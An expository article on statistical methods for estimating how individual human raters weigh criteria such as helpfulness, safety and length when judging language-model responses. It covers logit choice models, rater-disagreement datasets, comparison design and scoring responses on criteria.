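# Estimating how individual raters and groups of raters weigh criteria differently

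## What it means for raters to weigh criteria differently

Companies train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human judgments of the models' responses. The people who make these judgments, called raters or annotators, often disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical example, in which one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Both users may see that the answer is thorough and long, but care about thoroughness and length to different degrees. Such properties are called criteria, and a rater's criterion weight is how much a criterion counts in that rater's judgments. Researchers estimate these weights from raters' choices, using statistical methods that come largely from economics and psychology.

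Raters usually make pairwise comparisons, in which they see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. Comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of using these comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters compare or rank responses. Second, where several raters judged the same response, developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority vote. Third, developers fit a reward model, which assigns a score to any response. Fourth, they train the language model to produce responses that score higher.

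In its standard form the reward model gives response A a single score r(A), and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.50, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to 1. This is called the Bradley–Terry model. It has no term for the individual rater, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, it implicitly assumes that all raters share the same preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the model therefore treats raters as interchangeable and a conflict between two of them as noise around a common truth. They acknowledge that such pooled models have worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

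### The logit choice model

A model that lets raters differ needs only a small change. For rater a,

$$P_a(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(w_a \cdot (x_A - x_B))$$

Here x_A is the list of response A's scores on the criteria, say helpfulness and safety, and x_B is the same list for response B. The difference x_A - x_B is A's advantage on each criterion, which is negative where B scores higher. The list w_a holds rater a's weights, one per criterion. The dot means multiplying each advantage by its weight and adding the products.

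Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) justify the sigmoid in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Each rater assigns a utility to each response, a random disturbance shifts each utility at the moment of judgment, and the rater picks the response whose shifted utility is higher. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing A is exactly the sigmoid of the utility gap. The logit choice model also assumes that utility is a weighted sum of criteria, so a rater usually picks the response with the larger weighted sum, and does so more reliably as the gap grows. Train (2010) gives the textbook treatment in *Logit*.

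Rearranging the formula shows that the weighted sum equals the log-odds of choosing A, the logarithm of P/(1 − P). If A gains one unit on a criterion and nothing else changes, the log-odds rise by that criterion's weight w, which multiplies the odds by e^w. A weight of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a weight of 2 by about 7.4. A weight of zero means the criterion makes no difference to this rater, and a negative weight means the rater dislikes it.

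The size of a weight depends on the unit. Halving the size of the steps on a helpfulness scale halves the weight on helpfulness, even though the rater hasn't changed. Health economists, who use the same model to study patients' choices, ran into this problem long ago. *Preferences for prenatal diagnosis of sickle‐cell disorder* compared how potential patients and health-care providers weigh accuracy, timing and miscarriage risk. These attributes have no common unit, so the study compared ratios of weights instead of the weights themselves. Such a ratio is the rate at which a person would trade one attribute for another, which *Genomic testing to determine drug response* calls by the economists' term, the marginal rate of substitution.

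For a single rater, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression, with the score differences as predictors and the choice as the outcome. Many reward models have the same mathematical form. Liu and colleagues describe a linear version in which a neural network supplies the scores. With the language model LLaMA 7B, there are 4,096 unnamed scores, and their weights are the same for every rater.

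### Two raters and their average

Suppose response A is 2 units more helpful than B and 1 unit less safe, so that x_A − x_B = (2, −1). The first rater has weights (1, 1). The weighted sum is 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, so this rater picks A 73% of the time. The second rater has weights (0.5, 2). The sum is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = −1, and σ(−1) = 0.27, so this rater picks A 27% of the time. For the first rater, one extra unit of helpfulness makes up for the loss of one unit of safety, while the second rater needs four extra units of helpfulness to make up for the same loss.

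If a pool contains many such raters, half of each kind, the share of choices in favour of A is the average of 0.73 and 0.27, which is 0.50. Dong and colleagues show that a single reward is in effect trained to match this average, which it can do only by giving A and B equal scores. The pooled model would give the same result if every rater were indifferent, although none of these raters is. The scores also depend on the mix of raters. With eight raters of the first kind for every two of the second, the average rises to 0.64 and A scores higher than B, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

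When two responses differ only in helpfulness, by 2 units, both raters favor the more helpful one, choosing it with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73. Raters who value both criteria can favor different responses only when each response is better on one of the criteria.

With more than two responses, the pooled scores rank responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating another from the set. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model. They treat the rater's identity as "hidden context", information that affects the judgment but that the reward model does not receive. In their example, most users of an imaginary chatbot for college applicants come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an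 American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little but harms the poorer students a lot. Halpern and colleagues add the classic complaint that Borda counts can favour bland responses over ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the raters' pooled preferences. Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a pooled probability of two thirds. To match these probabilities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A by the same amount, which is impossible because the three gaps must add up to zero. Pooling can produce such a cycle even when no individual rater's preferences contain one.

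### Five sources of disagreement

It would be a mistake to put every disagreement down to weights. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording and subjective interpretation as well as to plural values, and some of it is plain error. A slightly longer formula helps to keep the possibilities apart:

$$P_a(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\beta_a \, w_a \cdot (x_A^a - x_B^a) + c_a)$$

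The new symbols are a consistency factor β_a, a constant c_a, and a superscript on the scores, which may now differ from rater to rater. Disagreement can come from any of these, or from the lack of a preference to model:

- Different weights (w_a). The raters see the same advantages and drawbacks and trade them off differently, as in the example.
- Different readings of a criterion (x^a). To one rater "helpful" may mean informative, to another emotionally supportive and to a third actionable, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out. These raters could give helpfulness the same weight and still choose different responses. Each may also be perfectly consistent, so asking them again would not expose the problem.
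- Different consistency (β_a). Give the first rater of the example a factor of 3 and the probability of choosing A goes up from 0.73 to 0.95; with a factor of 0.2 it drops to 0.55. The rate of exchange between helpfulness and safety stays the same throughout. Because β_a multiplies every weight, choices alone make the two hard to separate.
- Different response habits (c_a). Some raters favour whichever response appears first, and on other forms of the task some avoid ties or the ends of a rating scale. Habits can also shift within one person: *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort the labels systematically.
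- No settled preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they hold no opinion, partly to be cooperative. In such a case there is no w_a to find, though a regression will still return numbers.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who forms a preference on the spot, and picks A over B in 75% of contexts, has a weak preference that a model of random choice can describe reasonably well. They object that the same model fits equally well when the person has no underlying preference, or when the variation comes from the wording of the question.

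Coyne argues that whether a trained model should preserve differences in raters' weights depends on the raters' job. If raters stand in for the designers and apply the designers' standards to new cases, their disagreement is statistical noise and a majority vote is often appropriate. If they serve as a sample of what a community thinks, the goal is to measure the spread of opinion.

### What raters disagree about in practice

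The most direct evidence on the causes comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, who obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets previously available only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four of its 189 raters compared each pair and marked their preference as slight or significant, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and roughly 1,000 raters. Three to five of them scored each response in a pair separately from 1 to 5, so the preference is the difference between two scores.

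A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed on which response was better, unless every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. Under this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

Reward models capture little of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that score gaps on contested pairs were much like those on pairs where raters agreed, even when they trained the models on every individual label instead of the majority's. The two-rater example would predict small gaps on contested pairs. They also measured how well the size of the gap separates contested from agreed pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Models that give each response a single score reached between 0.40 and 0.49, while models that predict a spread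 of scores reached up to 0.65. A spread shows that people differ over a response, but not which criterion divides them.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories in four classes: task underspecification, response style (verbosity, format, aesthetic taste and complexity), refusals (the next four in the table) and errors. Three of them independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's κ of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shares add up to about 160% because a pair could have several causes. The last column applies the logit choice model to the researchers' categories and is not part of their taxonomy.

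| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Could it be a difference in weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | 20% | 22% | No; raters have different tasks in mind |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Yes, on length |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Yes, on lists, headings and so on |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Only if someone can name and score the quality |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Yes, unless raters imagine different readers |
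| Safety | 16% | 0% | Yes, unless raters differ on what is dangerous |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Partly; raters may differ on whether the task was possible |
| Comply vs. refuse | 5% | 4% | Yes, on helpfulness against safety |
| Refuse vs. refuse | 20% | 0% | Yes, on tone or offers of help |
| Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and errors | 14% | 24% | Only if the raters noticed the same errors |

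Underspecified prompts are the clearest case of raters disagreeing for a reason other than weights. One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One response described itself as robust and scalable, and the other displayed a database command prompt. Raters who disagree about which is better may weigh criteria identically but have different ideas of what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues note that raters may also disagree about responses with errors, because errors can be hard to detect or because raters judge their impact differently. Only the second reason is a difference in weights.

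Verbosity, the most frequent cause in both datasets, looks like the best candidate, but a single weight on length implies that a rater always prefers longer responses or always prefers shorter ones. A rater who finds 53 words on gold and silver necklaces too few and 356 too many does neither, so modeling that rater's preference requires a criterion such as distance from a preferred length.

The shares depend on the prompts as much as on the raters. HelpSteer2 shows no disagreement over safety, most likely because its prompts seldom raised the issue. MultiPref, by contrast, includes prompts from a collection built to test harmlessness. The samples are also small, so a share of 20% among 100 pairs has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

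Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. The categories of disagreement make that plausible, but they classify pairs of answers rather than raters, so they don't establish how any one rater weighs a criterion. A rater who chose at random between a long answer and a short one could also contribute to a disagreement that a reader would classify under verbosity. To show that a rater gives weight to length, the rater's choices must lean the same way on length across many pairs, and the rater should mostly repeat a choice when shown the same pair again.

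## Choosing data that can reveal a rater's weights

Few public datasets allow both of these checks. Developers usually collect preference data to train a single reward model, which needs many labelled pairs but no record of who labelled them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters in HH-RLHF, an early and widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic. That is almost 1,500 comparisons per rater, plenty for estimating individual weights, but the published data don't show who made which comparison, so only a pooled model is possible.

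Rater identifiers help only if each rater made enough judgments. A rater who compared five pairs and chose the longer response every time may care a lot about length, or may have chosen at random, which would give the same result one time in 32. When a criterion predicts every choice, logistic regression can't produce a finite estimate of its weight, because the fit keeps improving as the weight grows. Extra criteria make this problem more likely. With five criteria and five comparisons, some set of weights will almost always predict every choice.

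The responses must also differ on the criteria of interest. The logit choice model multiplies each weight by the difference x_A − x_B on that criterion. If the two responses in every pair are equally safe, the safety weight is multiplied by zero, and every value of it fits the choices equally well. The weight is then not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not determine it.

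Several raters should judge the same items. Researchers could do without this overlap if the criteria captured everything that matters and each rater's weights stayed the same across topics, but neither is safe to assume. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 is weak on that topic. Men would then give GPT-4 lower scores because of what they asked, even if their tastes were the same as women's. Raters who judge the same items can't differ for this reason.

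Finally, raters should judge some items more than once. If a rater's estimated weights are all small, the rater may have chosen erratically or consistently used a criterion that nobody scored. Repeated items help distinguish these two cases. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used feedback datasets rarely contain repeats, and suggest that even a small set would be informative.

### Four datasets

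Four public datasets come closest to these requirements, though none meets them all.

PRISM links the survey answers of 1,500 people to their conversations with 21 language models. Kirk and colleagues recruited them in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked each participant to hold six conversations on topics they chose: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn.

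Any two scores for the same message can be converted into a pairwise comparison, so PRISM's data suit the logit choice model. The later turns add less information than their number suggests, because both answers come from the same model and tend to be similar. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to limit answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. The limit makes sense for comparing models, but it removes much of the variation needed to estimate a weight on length, the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so they rated the same items only by chance. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, but they didn't necessarily see the same answers.

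In DICES, by contrast, dozens of people judge each conversation. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters answered detailed questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. In DICES-990, raters in the United States and India each judged some of the 990 conversations, while in DICES-350, American raters each judged all 350.

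The overall safety label in DICES is calculated from a rater's answers and marks a conversation as unsafe if the rater answered "Yes" to at least one question. A regression of the label on the answers would therefore only recover this rule. To learn what influences a rater's answers, researchers must predict them from something else, such as the topic and degree of harm, which experts labelled for every conversation in DICES-350.

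The quality filter also needs care. Aroyo and colleagues removed 13 raters from DICES-990 and 19 from DICES-350, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both datasets in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* and also treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a warning sign. They checked suspect raters by hand before excluding them, but filtering on disagreement can remove people whose weights are unusual.

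Community Alignment, from Meta, is the largest of the four. Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired 3,603 raters in five countries through a data-labelling company and told them to rely on their own opinions. That instruction matters, since raters who apply a company's rubric reveal the rubric's weights. The raters chose the best of four responses, first for prompts that the researchers supplied and then for their own. A choice among four needs only a slightly more general formula, in which the probability that rater a picks response j is

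$$P_a(j) = \frac{\exp(w_a \cdot x_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{4} \exp(w_a \cdot x_k)}$$

With two responses instead of four, this reduces to the earlier sigmoid formula. At least ten raters judged each of 2,582 prompts, which allows direct comparisons between raters. However, the researchers generated the supplied prompts with instructions to avoid politics, health, hate speech and safety concerns, so they probably reveal little about how raters weigh safety.

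Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 American raters score the same 150 prompts for harm, on the assumption that an AI would answer each one helpfully and accurately. There are no responses to judge, which let the researchers collect more judgments per rater. Because each score stands alone, a strict rater may score everything high, and the model needs a constant c_a for that rater's general level:

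$$\text{score}_a = c_a + w_a \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

Here x describes the prompt, for example how strongly it involves self-harm or crime. The weights show which harms alarm a rater most, but not how much helpfulness the rater would give up to avoid them.

| | PRISM | DICES | Community Alignment | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 990: 173; 350: 123 (before filtering) | 3,603 | 100 |
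| Judgments | 68,371 scored responses | 990: 72,104 rated conversations; 350: 43,050 | 233,319 choices | 15,000 scores |
| Judgments per rater | Median of 19 sets of responses | 990: about 417 on average; 350: 350 | Median of 67 | 150 |
| Recruitment | Prolific; English speakers born in 75 countries, with census-matched UK and US samples | Paid contractors; 990: US and India; 350: US | Labelling company; US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Prolific; US |
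| Background recorded | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, country | Age, gender, ethnicity, location | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics, country | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion and others |
| Attitudes recorded | Importance of AI behaviours; values in own words | None | Reasons for 44% of choices | Moral views, values, empathy, familiarity with AI |
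| Source of responses | 21 models | A chatbot under provocation | Llama 3.3 70B, mostly asked for "diverse values" | None; DeepSeek-V3 wrote the prompts |
| Judging format | Slider, 1–100 | No, Yes or Unsure | Best of four | Slider, 0–100 |
| Raters per item | Usually one | 990: 60–70; 350: all | Ten or more on 2,582 prompts | All |
| Repeats to the same rater | A few, by accident | 990: possible for 13 raters who worked in both rounds | None described | None |
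| Best suited to | Comparing stated values with choices | Comparing how groups judge the same conversations | Individual weights on content and format | Individual weights on kinds of harm |
| Poorly suited to | Individual weights on many criteria | Trade-offs between safety and helpfulness | Weights on safety | Choices between responses |

### Which preferences a dataset can measure

Even a large dataset with many judgments per rater may reveal nothing about how raters weigh a particular criterion. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. A preference is measurable if the responses to a prompt differ on the relevant feature, and expressed if that feature predicts which response raters choose. Measurability depends only on the responses, so researchers can check it before paying for any judgments.

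To find which preferences each dataset can measure, Movva and colleagues trained a small neural network on the differences between paired responses. The network reduced these differences to 32 features per dataset, about four of them active in a typical pair, and a language model described each feature in words. Raters in both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to talk to the model about something important to them, but the responses vary in different ways. In PRISM, they differ mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. For example, refusing to express a personal opinion on a controversial topic has a prevalence of 20%. In Community Alignment, the style is more uniform and the content varies, such as whether a response offers practical steps or advice on mindset (15%), or whether it stresses sustainability (13%). PRISM is therefore better for estimating the weight raters give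 to refusal, and Community Alignment for the weight they give to practical advice.

Movva and colleagues think the sampling methods probably explain why PRISM's 21 models produced less varied content than Community Alignment's single model. PRISM's models responded independently, and their default responses are similar. Community Alignment's model was instructed to represent diverse values and wrote several responses at once, so it could make each one different from the others. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling.

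The two datasets also differ in their prompts and in the permitted length of responses, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of sampling. Zhang, Milli and colleagues isolated it by keeping PRISM's opening prompts and varying only the responses. They used the original responses from 21 models, independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, or responses that Llama wrote together to represent diverse values. An automated judge then chose the more traditional response in each set, and the researchers trained models on its choices. With one common training method and a small Llama model, the trained model gave the more traditional answer 49% of the time with independent Llama samples, 56% with the 21 models and 81% with the diverse responses, where 50% means no change from the original model. The judge applied the same criterion in all three cases, but only the diverse responses let its choices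 reveal much about that criterion.

In a survey of 15,000 people by the same researchers, preferences for traditional or secular responses varied widely within each of five countries. But when models sampled four responses independently, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained a traditional one. Asking the models for diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Raters who differ in this preference would look alike in data without traditional responses.

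More variety can make a rater's weights misleading if the added material is irrelevant to the prompt. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowers a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with the prompts. A regression would assign these raters a negative weight on sustainability, though they may dislike irrelevant material rather than sustainability itself.

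### Designing new comparisons

Researchers who collect their own data can avoid such mix-ups by controlling how the responses differ. They can follow the example of conjoint analysis, a market research method in which people choose between invented products. The researchers vary attributes such as price and size independently, so that a large product is as likely to be cheap as expensive, and then estimate how much each attribute affects people's choices.

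In ordinary AI responses, features tend to vary together. A response with a safety warning, for instance, is usually longer than one without. Suppose that in every pair, response A is one unit longer than B and contains one more warning. A rater with weights of −1 on length and 0 on warnings will pick A with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. So will a rater with weights of 0 on length and −1 on warnings. These pairs can't distinguish the two raters, however many are collected. But if A is one unit longer and B has the extra warning, the first rater still picks A 27% of the time, while the second picks it 73% of the time.

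Even an imperfect correlation r between the differences on two criteria multiplies the sampling variance of each weight by roughly 1/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.9, researchers need about five times as many comparisons for the same precision. Li and colleagues, whose descriptions of prompts overlapped heavily, kept this factor below 5 for every feature in their regression.

The size of the differences matters as well. For a single criterion, one comparison adds

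$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

to the precision of the weight (one divided by its squared standard error), where d is the difference between the responses and p is the probability of choosing A. A larger d helps until the choice becomes a foregone conclusion. For a rater with a weight of 1, the contribution is 0.20 at a difference of one unit, 0.42 at two units and only 0.28 at four. With several criteria, researchers can have large differences and an open choice at once, by making A better on one criterion and B better on another. Some pairs should still differ on one criterion only. If A's lead in helpfulness always equals B's lead in safety, the choices reveal the gap between the two weights but not the size of either.

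Text is harder to control than price. Shortening an answer usually removes information, so length and completeness change together. For PluriHarms, DeepSeek-V3 wrote eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. A search algorithm then selected 150 of the results to cover many kinds of harm and value evenly, with an emphasis on borderline cases. Covering harms evenly doesn't guarantee that they vary independently, since two harms can each be common and still always occur together. The intended levels of harm also matched how people saw the prompts only roughly, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Researchers therefore need to score the finished texts and check the correlations between criteria before they collect judgments.

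Researchers who have a large pool of responses can select informative pairs from it. Movva and colleagues tried this for the choice between paragraphs and bulleted lists, the feature on which Community Alignment's raters differed most. When they used only a few conversations per rater, conversations whose responses differed most on this feature improved predictions more than randomly chosen ones. Selecting pairs by their features doesn't bias the estimated weights if the model is correct, but selecting them by the raters' choices can, for example by discarding pairs on which raters disagreed.

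### More raters or more judgments per rater

The 15,000 judgments in PluriHarms came from 100 raters with 150 judgments each. The same number could have come from 750 raters with 20 each, and which is better depends on the question. Let τ be the standard deviation of raters' true weights on a criterion, and let s²/n be the sampling variance of one rater's estimated weight after n judgments. With R raters, the standard error of the average weight is approximately

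$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + s^2/n}{R}}$$

Suppose τ = 0.5 and s² = 5, which is about right for comparisons between responses one unit apart. The standard error of the average weight is then 0.053 with 100 raters making 150 judgments each and 0.026 with 750 raters making 20 each, so the larger group is better for describing a population. But the standard error of an individual rater's weight is 0.18 after 150 judgments and 0.50 after 20, and an error of 0.50 is as large as the typical difference between raters.

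Researchers who instead want to know how much raters differ need to estimate τ itself. The best number of judgments per rater is then about s²/τ², or 20 in this example. With fewer, noise obscures the differences between raters, and with more, the budget covers too few raters. A study with several correlated criteria needs more judgments per rater because s² is larger.

Comparing groups also requires many raters. After filtering, DICES-350 has 104 raters, of whom 13 are multiracial. Collecting more judgments from those 13 people would give a more precise estimate of how they judge, but little information about how other multiracial people do.

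A mixed design can serve several purposes. With a budget of 15,000 judgments, for example, 300 raters could make 50 each: 10 on pairs that everyone sees, 35 on pairs drawn at random from a larger pool, and 5 on pairs the rater has already judged. The repeated pairs should appear well after the originals, with the two responses swapped, so that a rater who always picks the left-hand response doesn't look consistent.

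## Scoring responses on the criteria

Before researchers can estimate any weights, they need a score for every response on every criterion, the list x in the logit choice model. A short program can count words, headings and links, but counting telltale phrases is a poor way to measure helpfulness or safety. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, computed twelve features from the text of PRISM's responses and compared them with participants' ratings of the responses they had chosen. Cautionary phrases were almost unrelated to ratings of safety, as was the density of numbers and names to ratings of factuality. For criteria like these, researchers can ask people or a language model for ratings, or let an algorithm discover features in the data.

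### Ratings by people

Human ratings are the natural choice when a criterion concerns how a response strikes a reader. The same raters who choose between responses could even score them on each criterion, using their own sense of words like "helpful". But someone who likes a response tends to score it highly on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. The criterion scores then partly reflect the choice they are supposed to explain.

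*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early study of both criterion scores and overall judgments. It used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by models of the time. One group of raters marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error. A separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then regressed the overall scores on the errors with the lasso, which sets weak weights to exactly zero.

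Six of the ten errors lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt had much smaller weights. The other four errors, which included harmful content, had no weight, but each occurred in less than 1% of responses, so there was too little data to tell much about their effect.

Raters may care more about facts than the low weight on factual errors suggests, because an error that nobody notices can't lower a score. Hosking and his co-authors checked a sample of responses themselves and found that the paid raters missed many factual errors. The raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and noise in a criterion's scores usually brings its estimated weight closer to zero.

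The study also found signs of a halo effect. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Raters still marked them as having more factual errors and more self-contradictions. In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to sound either authoritative or unsure, and raters overlooked more factual errors in the assertive responses.

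Using separate groups of raters, as in this study, keeps a rater's overall judgment from influencing the criterion scores, but it can't remove the influence of an impression that most readers share, such as trust in a confident tone.

### Scores from a language model

A language model can score far more responses than people can. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) studied votes from Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. They had an inexpensive model, GLM 5.2, score 256,634 responses for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. As a check, they had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample, and estimated that the two models would put 81% of responses in the same band (low, middle or high). However, the models' scores often differed for responses in the middle band, and matching scores can both be wrong.

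Some models grade much more harshly than others. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade student essays and found that their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. This matters less in pairwise comparisons, because a model that takes 50 points off every response leaves the difference x_A − x_B unchanged. But researchers should score all responses with the same version of the same model, because upgrading to a newer version shifted the essay scores by as much as 133 points. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate.

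Bunched scores are a more serious problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested twelve models and found that the responses people had chosen often scored above 8 out of 10, while the rejected ones scored only slightly lower, with many ties. Those were overall ratings, but criterion scores can bunch too. 40% of the Arena responses got a perfect 10 for accuracy. Tied pairs provide no information about a criterion's weight, so researchers can ask the model which response shows more of the criterion. This gives the direction of the difference but not its size.

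Language models show halo effects as well. In Sunkavalli's tests, when a model scored several dimensions in a single reply, its general impression of the essay influenced all the scores. Asking about each dimension separately halved this effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate questions for the same reason. Irrelevant names can also sway a model. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding a famous investor's or entrepreneur's endorsement to a prompt about business models shifted the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points, so it seems wise to hide which company's model wrote a response.

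### Features discovered from the data

People and language models can only score responses on criteria that someone has thought of. Movva and colleagues' method, which found the unexpected pattern about sustainability in Community Alignment, doesn't need a list of criteria in advance. It has five steps.

1. **Subtract embeddings.** An embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting B's numbers from A's gives a list e that represents how the responses differ.
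2. **Find recurring differences.** The small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, compresses e into 32 features and then tries to reconstruct e from them. The limit of about four active features per pair pushes each feature to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value that B does.
3. **Describe the features.** A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different samples of pairs.
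4. **Check the descriptions.** Another model reads 300 new pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. The researchers keep the best description, and drop the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant.
5. **Relate the features to choices.** A logistic regression estimates how each feature predicts the raters' choices, controlling for length:

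$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here z_j is the value of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Each regression includes only one feature, so β_j is adjusted for length but not for the other features. Estimating a criterion's weight in the full sense requires a regression that includes all the features.

On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed the fidelity check. The average correlation was only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough labels, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on them. The explanations raters gave for their choices in Community Alignment provide some evidence that the labels are meaningful. Of these explanations, 60% matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

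Together, the features captured on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. The figure ranged from 93% on Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF, so the features can miss much of what matters to raters. For example, they probably miss whether an answer is correct. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show correctness.

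Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, also discover criteria and describe them in words. In experiments on moral dilemmas and film choices, each with about 450 people, steering a preference model towards the discovered criteria improved its predictions of new choices. The predictions improved further when participants could correct the model's description of their preferences. Discovered criteria, like any others, can have a separate weight for each rater, and some methods learn the criteria and the weights together.

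### Missing and correlated criteria

However researchers obtain the scores, leaving out a criterion can distort the weights on the others. Suppose a rater gives detail a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0. In every pair, one response is a unit longer. In 90% of pairs the longer response is also a unit more detailed, and in the other 10% it is a unit less detailed. The rater then picks the longer response with probability

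$$0.9 \times \sigma(1) + 0.1 \times \sigma(-1) = 0.685$$

A model with length as its only criterion turns this into a weight of ln(0.685/0.315) = 0.78 on length, even though the rater doesn't care about length at all. Scoring detail solves the problem only if the scores are accurate. The last row of the table shows the result with unlimited data when the less detailed response gets the higher detail score in a fifth of pairs.

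| Criteria in the model | Estimated weight on detail | Estimated weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Detail and length, both scored correctly | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Length only | – | 0.78 |
| Detail and length, with detail wrong in 20% of pairs | 0.29 | 0.65 |

Length takes over most of the weight because it is a good predictor of detail and the scores contain no errors. The distortion can even reverse the sign of a weight. A rater with a weight of 1 on detail and −0.5 on length dislikes long responses, but the model with only length would give that rater a weight of +0.32 on length.

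Leaving out a criterion can also make raters with the same weights appear to differ. Suppose a second rater has the same weights as the first, 1 on detail and 0 on length, but judges pairs in which the longer response is more detailed only half the time. This rater picks the longer response half the time, so their estimated length weight is 0, compared with 0.78 for the first rater. Something similar could happen in PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts, if extra length added more useful detail on some topics than on others.

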